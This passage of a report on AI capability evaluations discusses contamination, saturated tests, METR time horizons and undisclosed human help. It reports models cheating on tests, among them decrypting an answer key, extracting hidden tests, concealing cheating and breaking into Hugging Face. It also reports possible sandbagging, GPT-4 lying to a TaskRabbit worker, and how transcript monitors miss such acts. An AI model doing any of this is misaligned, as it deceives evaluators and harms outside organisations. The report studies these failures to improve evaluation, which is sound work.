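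The leading score at the time was 80.9%, below this limit, so the total alone did not prove exposure. Stronger evidence was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning gave from memory roughly which version of the software had introduced it. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, or 400 problems, in Anthropic's comparison table. If the 31 problems are among the 82 faulty ones, and the same run produced both figures, more than 6 of its 80 percentage points came from problems that it had little chance of solving without having seen the answers.

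OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, over up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced details of the original repair for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the correct repair while asking the questions, so it might have given away the answer, but a judging model checked the strongest cases for this. These examples show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many, or how far each model's score would fall on new ones.

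The audit may also have missed some of the worst problems. OpenAI checked only problems that o3 often failed, but a model that has memorised the repair can pass a faulty problem every time. Any such problems would be among the 362 that the audit left out, and the true limit would then be lower than 83.6%. The same faults limit the score of a model that has not seen the repairs, however capable it is.

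OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When OpenAI checked whether models could recall material from SWE-bench Pro, it found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

### Answers found while the test is running

The checks on training data cannot detect an answer that the model finds during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search the web and read pages before answering. They distinguished searches that lead to the test's own files, to pages that contain the question, and to pages that contain both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, their main agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It often abandoned its own reasoning after finding one.

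Wang and colleagues' largest estimate of inflation, about 4 percentage points, is for biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be very difficult. The estimate matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions, 24.8%, and its score on the 77 questions where it never came across the test's files, 20.8%. They assume that these 77 questions are as hard as the other 72. Even if that is true, the agent scored 8 points higher on the 72, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +22, so the difference could be due to chance. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers can account for at most 2 points of its score. Web search raised its score from 15.4% to 24.8%, and most of that gain probably came from legitimate research.

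BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, records that during this test the model realised it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. Encryption can keep answers out of training data, but it won't stop an agent that recognises the test and can decrypt the file.

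Correcting for unintended solutions changed the score only slightly. Using an improved detection method, Anthropic found three more in the best single-agent run of Opus 4.6, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents working together, Anthropic flagged 11 solutions with the same method. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got eight right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got five right out of 11 problems rerun in the same way.

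The repeated runs showed that Opus 4.6 could solve most of those problems without cheating, so marking all 11 solutions as failures would have understated its ability. This matters for anyone making a rule-out claim. It is best to treat an answer obtained by cheating as missing data on the ability the test was meant to measure.

### Reading the transcripts

To find cheating, evaluators have to check the transcript, which records what the model did during the test. Transcripts of long agent tasks are too long for people to read in full, so CAISI gives each one to AI reviewers, along with a list of the kinds of cheating possible on that test. CAISI found that the reviewers were more reliable when they also had the intended solution and examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and had people check the results.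 Several reviewers score each transcript, which reduces the effect of any one reviewer's mistakes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar monitor on its cyber evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat in some runs. The technology news site The Decoder gives rates of attempted cheating ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Many of these attempts failed. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them.

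AISI calls its monitor's counts lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. On one test, Wang and colleagues' detector found 83.3% of the leaked answers that people had identified. Reviewers may also overlook forms of cheating that are not on their list. Asking the model is no substitute for review, because the models AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Transcript review is also poor at detecting whether a model saw the answers in training, because a memorised answer can look just like one the model worked out quickly.

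Evaluators can measure cheating by setting tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common tests and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no such trend in its own tests and thinks that training methods have a large influence. A model that passes an impossible task has almost certainly cheated, but the task may also encourage cheating by leaving no honest way to succeed, so the resulting rate is a poor estimate of cheating on ordinary tasks.

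### One model with three time horizons

Cheating affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol so much that METR could not settle on a result. METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had found in any public model tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

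| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the tasks honestly |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | The model could have solved the tasks honestly |

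The estimates can differ so widely because they depend on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model attempts twenty tasks that each take an expert 16 hours. It cheats on eight, and of the other twelve it solves six and fails six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if evaluators leave those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 45%, the three rates give time horizons of about 6, 16 and 43 hours. The gap can grow further when a model cheats mostly on the longest tasks, because few honest results remain for estimating how long a task it can complete. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks.

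METR's usual method counts cheating as failure. This is sensible when comparing models, because it gives no credit for breaking the rules. But when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability, it makes a wrong conclusion more likely, because it uses the lowest estimate of what the model can do. METR said none of its three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well be right, but the time-horizon test did not establish it, and cheating could have affected the other scores too.

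A model that looks for shortcuts can also do harm outside the test. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity benchmark run in July 2026.

### Closing the routes

Keeping test items private is the best protection against models being trained on them, though it makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Whenever an evaluator runs the items through a developer's service, the developer receives them, so the evaluator needs an agreement that the developer will not keep them or train on them. Replacing some of the items after each round limits the damage from a leak. If the evaluator keeps a random selection of old items, it can still compare new models with earlier ones, and a growing gap between scores on old and new items suggests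 that the old ones have leaked.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways tests leak, recommends questions whose answers no single source states, so that a model has to combine information instead of looking up the answer. It also warns that new questions offer no protection against an agent that can obtain them during the test. Such an agent could find even questions written the same day.

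Cutting off internet access prevents a model from looking up answers online, but it may also make a capable model look weak. CAISI found that agents in cyber tests had legitimate reasons to go online, such as installing software and reading documentation. It now runs coding tests offline, while its cyber tests let agents install software and visit a list of approved sites. Evaluators can also remove old versions of the code and leftover solution files, where a model could find answers, and use hidden checks to catch a solution written only to pass the known ones. CAISI also rewrote its instructions after finding that some had never told models which shortcuts counted as cheating.

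Evaluators should log all network traffic, even when they believe the environment is secure, because these logs don't depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation. In 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet.

Some runs will still involve cheating, so evaluators should report three scores, with those runs counted as failures, left out, and counted as successes, along with the number of runs affected. If all three scores are below the threshold, cheating during the test doesn't affect the decision. If some are above it and others below, the evaluator should close the loophole and repeat the affected tasks, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp. This takes time and computing power, and the model may find another loophole.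 Until the new runs are finished, a developer that wants to claim its model is below the threshold should use the highest of the three scores.

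## Tests too easy or too hard to measure the capability

Even a genuine score can contain almost no information if the test is too easy or too hard. If 97 of every 100 teams escape the escape-room owner's practice room, she can't tell good teams from excellent ones. She also can't tell average players from beginners if only one team in 100 escapes. Losing information near the top of a test is called a ceiling effect, and losing it near the bottom is called a floor effect. Evaluators call a test saturated when the leading models have reached its ceiling.

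### How far a gain in ability moves the score

Test designers often use a logistic model, in which the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An AI system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The table shows how a one-unit gain changes the score on a test of 50 equally difficult items.

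| Score before | Score after | Extra correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 23% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 73% | 11.6 |
| 90% | 96% | 3.0 |
| 97% | 98.9% | 0.9 |

The gain in ability is the same in every row, but it adds about 12 correct answers in the middle and only about one at either end, a difference easily lost in chance variation. After improving by one unit, a system that started at 97% has about a 39% chance of scoring no higher than before, compared with about 1% for a system that started at 50%.

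### Why a passed test proves little

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a skill an attacker would need supports ruling out a dangerous capability, but that a high score is ambiguous. A high score removes that support without proving that the model is dangerous.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and that any dangerous model would pass a certain test. When only 20% of harmless models can pass, a pass raises the probability of danger to 68%. Once 95% of harmless models can pass, a pass raises it only to 31%. A failure would still rule out the danger, but few models would fail.

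Ho and Berg found in mid-2025 that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models mostly scored below experts on the public sets in early 2023, but clearly outscored experts two years later. Some of these sets were weak evidence even before they saturated. In one, models must find errors planted in published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

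OpenAI's results for o3, a 2025 model that is now several generations old, led to a dispute about what can be concluded when a model saturates a test. The system card reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described the first as "reaching saturation", and o3 matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on the others. The company said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, which would cross its High threshold. It still placed o3 below that threshold, without explaining how the results supported this or what results would have put o3 above it.

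Critics correctly objected that such scores could not rule out the capability. OpenAI's conclusion could still have been correct, since none of the tests measured whether a novice could do the laboratory work. The two sides disagreed mainly about what a developer should do when its tests can no longer show whether a model has the capability. A developer that keeps the weaker safeguards until someone proves danger is treating a saturated test as if the model had scored poorly on it.

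Soon afterwards, Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Opus 4, applying its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified, despite their doubts about the tests. Anthropic was less consistent about individual tests. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said one biology test had saturated and that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". It then used the same test for the Claude 4 models and reported that they were below the threshold, without mentioning the earlier warning.

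A threshold can also be higher than the maximum possible score. In Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times the internet group's score of 25%. As Ho and Berg point out, that would require a score of 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, no result could have crossed the threshold.

### What the newest system cards do

OpenAI no longer claims to rule out serious biological help from its strongest models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's November 2026 system card, reports that both models meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry and the highest threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI therefore now claims to rule out only Critical capability.

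The evidence about that level is mixed. According to the commentary, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the High-level biology tests and a little higher overall on the Critical-level tests. But Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found both improvements and declines. The commentary suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the tests and held back. Chance could also explain a small fall, especially on tests where scores were already near the maximum. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because harder questions would restore the lost information only if the model was trying.

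In cybersecurity, models have reached the top level of the threshold scale. A developer can still measure whether its next model is better at hacking, but there is no higher level that would require stronger safeguards. The commentary suggests adding a fifth level. Anthropic has had a similar shortage of useful tests for AI research ability, and has responded partly by surveying its own staff.

### The edge of METR's task suite

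METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but estimating it requires tasks that the model often fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. After the change, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By February, METR (2026) was already calling the larger suite nearly saturated. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take an expert 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours.

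Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours that month. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the test. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. The estimate is still useful as evidence that the model can do long tasks, because even the lower end of the interval is a full working day. It can't show that the model is incapable of a week's work, since 40 hours is well inside the interval.

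Other evidence does little to narrow the range. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis of Mythos Preview, extrapolates from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to an estimate of 87 hours, which is above METR's whole interval. It also cites Anthropic's finding that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

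### Why the fitted curve matters most at the edge

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, the longest the evaluators have. To estimate its 50% horizon, they have to assume how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. If each doubling of task length halves the odds, the model reaches 50% after two doublings, at 16 hours. If each doubling cuts the odds by only a third, which fits the four-hour result equally well, it reaches 50% at about 43 hours.

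METR estimates the slope from the model's results on all the tasks, including very short ones. A mistake in this calculation affected its published horizons until March 2026. Its fitting method penalised steep curves, although its description of the statistical model included no such penalty. This made the curves too shallow, so strong models' horizons were mostly too long and weak models' too short. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

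The same note tests how far other reasonable choices would change the estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Count all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | As low as about 8 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |

The second row is strange because giving the model credit for extra successes shortens its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. The logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours.

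The last row depends mostly on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. A few tasks can move the time horizon by hours, so METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

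The human completion times add more uncertainty. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks with the longest listed times, because overestimating a task moves it up the list. A rough correction would shorten the strongest models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

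But the horizons may also be too short, because METR averages the times of people who finished a task and leaves out those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

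The same reanalysis found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation tested. An error that makes every horizon twice as long doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, but a decision to release a model depends on how capable that model is.

Other suites have reached the same limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports on tasks that a model must do without writing out its reasoning. The model was close to the suite's ceiling, so the estimate of its time horizon is imprecise, ranging from 8 minutes to 1 hour. Even the low end is above the 7 minutes that the suite's developers had expected models to exceed by 2028, which is good evidence that they underestimated the speed of progress.

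### Ceilings made by faulty items

Faulty items can also lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly, as they did for SWE-bench Verified. If the answer key is wrong for 10% of the items, that maximum is 90%. A model that scores 88% then seems to have 12 points left to gain but has only two, and no model could reach a threshold of 95% by answering correctly.

Transcripts can show whether a model failed a task or the task was faulty. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from the paper's code and data. This isn't a dangerous capability, but measuring it had run into the same problems. An AI reviewer searched the transcripts for signs of problems, and the researchers themselves read the flagged runs and the failed ones.

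They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks, including wrong answer keys, badly worded questions and tasks that nobody could complete. In 20 tasks, agents could take shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file instead of running the code. The errors mostly lowered scores and the shortcuts raised them, so the average could have looked reasonable because two large mistakes partly cancelled out. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose either problem.

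Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the affected tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The new version was still saturated. The best agent scored 100%, and the next four each failed one task, scoring 97.4%. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for even the perfect score extends down to 91%.

The ceiling persisted on 19 tasks from mostly different fields, such as physics and engineering. This is some evidence that the agents had a general skill, but the researchers' corrections to this set may have raised its scores. In the final round of corrections, they looked for errors only in tasks that agents had failed, and removed five of the set's 24 tasks. An agent that had failed only those five and one other would have gone from 75% to 95%. Evaluators should remove faulty tasks, but they should check passed tasks as carefully as failed ones, or their corrections will mostly raise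 scores.

### Floors in trials and model tests

In an uplift trial, a task that is too hard hides the benefit of AI as much as one that is too easy. With 76 people per arm, one extra unit of ability (in log-odds) would raise expected successes from 38 to about 56 if half would succeed without AI, but only from about one to two if 1% would. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was close to the second case.

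If a task is so hard that neither group in a trial can finish it, the trial will find no difference in completion rates, even if the AI system helped people a lot with the early steps. This floor effect is easily mistaken for evidence that the system gives little help. The low success rate is still informative, since it shows that few people like the participants can complete the work under those conditions. But an attacker with more time might get past the step that stopped everyone, and the trial can't show how much the system would help after that.

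A test can also seem harder than it is because of how evaluators run it. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research evaluation, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. On the corrected CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 51% with the researchers' own scaffold and 95% with OpenAI's. Someone who saw only the 51% would think that models still had plenty of room to improve on the test.

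A low score on a test that is too hard is poor support for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the test may demand more skill than causing harm would. A model that can't complete a 32-step network attack might still be able to teach a criminal the three steps he was missing. Evaluators should therefore include tasks below the level of concern as well as above it.

### Building tests with room at both ends

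Spreading items over a range of difficulty makes a test useful for longer. In the logistic model, the information an item gives about an AI system is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the system's chance of answering correctly. An item is therefore most informative, or well matched to the system, when P is 50%. For a system that would score 97%, 50 equally difficult items provide only as much information as about 6 well-matched ones. If the evaluators instead spread the 50 items evenly in difficulty, from those that a mid-level system gets right 98% of the time to those that it gets right 2% of the time, the test provides as much information about the strong system as about 16 well-matched items would. However, the spread test measures the mid-level system less precisely, providing as much information as about 24 well-matched items instead of 50.

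Evaluators need to know how hard tasks are for AI systems, and how long the tasks take people doesn't reliably show this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rose steadily for longer ones. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A suite with many tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range mostly measures a single level of difficulty, even though it looks varied.

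Before they start, developers could also run the previous model and replace any test on which it scores above, say, 80%, which would leave room to measure improvement. A one-unit gain would then take the new model to 92% at most, where the test still provides some information. Developers should also state in advance the score above which they will no longer use a test to rule out the capability, and have qualified people attempt the hardest items to check that they can be solved.

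The hardest tasks are expensive to prepare because they take the most skilled labour. Timing three experts on each of ten 40-hour tasks takes 1,200 hours of work, even if every attempt succeeds. In biology, harder questions also pose a security risk. They tend to be closer to the real obstacles in making a weapon, so writing and reviewing them teaches more people about those obstacles.

### Cost and reliability at the same score

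Nadgir and colleagues object to retiring a test as soon as accuracy reaches the ceiling. They compared 20 combinations of model, settings and scaffold on the corrected CORE-Bench and found large differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4% on a high reasoning setting, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. With a saving like that, an attacker could make about two and a half times as many attempts for the same money.

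They also ran five agents on the tasks five more times. The agent with the highest average accuracy also gave the most consistent results. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%. None was clearly better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, so someone who can't check the answers gains less from such an agent than its accuracy suggests.

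Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Choosing for each task the best of the three scaffolds tested would have raised the score to 100%. That figure overstates what a user could achieve, because the choice relies on hindsight. Still, it shows that testing with only one scaffold can make a model look unable to do tasks it can do.

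These measurements show differences between models that accuracy scores don't, but they still can't rule out a dangerous capability. A developer might show that its new model is cheaper than the old one but no more accurate on the test, when the new model could also do harder tasks that the test doesn't include.

To test whether the agents helped people, Nadgir and colleagues had five of the paper's authors try to reproduce results from 20 papers, with random assignment to work with GPT-5.4 or without AI. Sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long. This figure is probably too low, because the researchers stopped every session at three hours, and five of the 25 sessions without AI reached that limit while none of those with AI did. The study measured speed rather than correctness, and five researchers testing a tool for their own paper are a narrow sample. Still, it measured a practical benefit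 that the saturated accuracy scores couldn't show.

### Open-ended tasks

Most saturated tests have answers that a program can check, unlike much real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, argues that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. It cites data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Staff may give better models harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is. But the data are still a good reason not to treat a long horizon on well-defined tasks as proof that a model can do research.

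METR has started to test this difference directly. In November 2026, it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the assessment added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

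Open-ended tasks leave room for models to improve, but they can be so hard at first that every model scores at the bottom. If no model produces a useful test design, a count of useful designs can't show whether the newest model came closer than the last one. Graders could instead score separate qualities, such as whether a design measures the intended skill and whether a model could cheat on it. The graders would have to be experts and spend hours on each new model. Their standards could also change, so evaluators would have to mix in unlabeled designs from older models to tell whether the models had improved or the graders had become more lenient.

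## Human help that goes unrecorded

Long, open-ended tasks also give people more chances to help the system they are testing. If evaluators credit the model with a result that people helped to produce, they will overestimate what it can do by itself. The owner of an escape room would make the same mistake about a team if a staff member told the players to look under the rug and then recorded only that they escaped.

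Some human help belongs in a good test. People do the elicitation, and when a software bug stops a model, someone should fix it. But if nobody records the help, readers can't tell how much of a success came from the model and how much from the expert helping it.

### Where people contribute

| What a person does | In the escape room | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a task the system can probably solve | Gives crossword fans a room full of word puzzles | A higher success rate than on typical tasks |
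| Breaks the task into steps | Posts the order of the puzzles on the wall | The plan |
| Writes tools for that one task | Lends the team a machine that decodes the room's cipher | Part of the solution |
| Gives hints | Mentions the rug | A way past the point where the system is stuck |
| Restarts failed runs | Resets the clock | Extra attempts |
| Picks the best output | Submits the best of five guesses at the door code | Judgment about quality |
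| Repairs and checks the output | Corrects one digit of the code | Fewer errors in what others see |

A little human help can triple a model's success rate on a long task. A model that completes each of ten steps 80% of the time will finish all ten in about 11% of runs. If someone rescues half of the failed steps, each step succeeds 90% of the time and the model finishes in about 35% of runs. The helper steps in only 1.3 times per run on average, and help this infrequent is easy to leave out of a report.

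### The best of several attempts

Restarting failed runs and picking the best output don't require anyone to touch the model's work. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 10%, the chance of having at least one success to report is 41% with five attempts, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Choosing the best attempt also raises scores. If a model's essays average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of five will average about 62.

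The higher figure is misleading if the person using the model can't recognise a success. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a program checks the answer, so any attacker can run the model twenty times and keep the run that worked. A biological protocol has no such check. If each plan has a one-in-five chance of working, an expert who can spot a workable plan will find at least one among five plans 67% of the time. A novice who picks one of the five at random will get a workable plan 20% of the time. The expert's judgement adds the other 47 percentage points, so a test that lets an expert choose will overstate how much the model helps novices.

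Selection also affects claims that AI systems can do research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and keep quiet about the rest. Acceptance depends partly on luck. When one leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a mediocre paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, at least one of three such papers will get in 58% of the time. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Readers can interpret that result only because they know about the other two.

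### A worker hired to solve a CAPTCHA

An early dispute over human help concerned GPT-4. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for the model described a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and it messaged a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker then solved the puzzle. Many people took the story to mean that a machine had hired and deceived a human on its own initiative.

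Later that year, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell examined a fuller account from the testers and argued that they had given GPT-4 far more guidance than the system card implied. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a person operated the websites for it. According to Mitchell, a person had also suggested using TaskRabbit. GPT-4 does seem to have come up with the false excuse on its own.

The test was therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could write a plausible lie in pursuit of a goal, but not that it could find, hire and manage a worker alone. OpenAI's overall assessment did not claim that it could, and found the model ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help. But the anecdote spread much further than the assessment, and one line listing what the testers did would have prevented most of the confusion.

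### How much of the espionage campaign was autonomous

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool to spy on about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per target.

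Anthropic also reported that the people chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and tricked the model into believing it was doing legitimate security testing. They approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it and decided which data to take. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so someone had to check its findings.

Some security researchers doubted the claimed share of autonomous work. They objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses the attackers used, that would let others investigate. They also noted that the attackers had relied mainly on common, freely available tools, and found it odd that the attackers got such reliable work from a model that researchers often had to correct. Outsiders cannot confirm the figure, though these objections don't show that it is wrong.

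Even an accurate percentage would be hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on what Anthropic counted and how much the human part mattered. If an intrusion takes 50 actions and people perform five of them, the AI has done 90% of the work, whether or not it could have succeeded alone. If it would have got each of those five actions right only half the time, its chance of completing the intrusion alone is at most about 3%. If the five actions were approvals that the hackers could have skipped, the AI would have been at least as likely to succeed without them.

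The autonomous share is also the wrong figure to argue over when making a decision about misuse. The campaign is direct evidence of what skilled hackers can do with the model. It would be more useful to know how many organisations the same hackers could have attacked in the same time without it, but neither Anthropic nor its critics could measure that.

### The enzyme and the Copenhagen dissertation

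A more recent dispute concerns a biology discovery that Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The company said its model made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, and the new system has a similar pattern of repeated DNA. Anthropic does not yet know what the new system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

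Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries a CNN report, reports that Anthropic's biologists told Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20. One agent noticed the repeats next to an unusual gene and filed a report, which the biologists then analysed and tested. Anthropic maintains that its researchers contributed only the initial instructions and the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

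Even in that description, people played an important part. They chose the enzyme family and the database, and they judged the agent's report worth following up. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author had worked in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing. Such experts may have ruled out unpromising searches before the first agent started.

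Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, claimed that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN that he had put drafts of his dissertation into his private account. He said that information about the work might have reached the model in training, which would be contamination, or that Anthropic's scientists might have brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the announcement suggested. He thinks the second explanation is more plausible, but says he can't show that Anthropic took his work.

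Two groups can also reach the same result independently, which is common in science. Anthropic could help outsiders choose between these explanations by publishing its full instructions and a list of the searches it tried before this one. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts, or with instructions from biologists who don't study these enzymes. For now, the announcement is reasonable evidence that Claude can speed up a search that experts have set up, but weak evidence about what it would find for anyone else.

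Anthropic was more specific about a smaller task in *Claude accelerates protein design*. Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw chemical data and a two-sentence prompt, and returned a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's own 96.33%. Readers know exactly what went into that run and what answer to compare it with, but they also need to know how many prompts or data files the company tried.

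### Studies that count the help

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". The trade site Help Net Security reported that, by OpenAI's figures, people had intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. Some interventions may only have saved time, so the success rate for agents working alone would lie between those two figures.

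Kirgis and colleagues went further and described each intervention. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agents had six days and $3,000 of model use, and they also had computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers.

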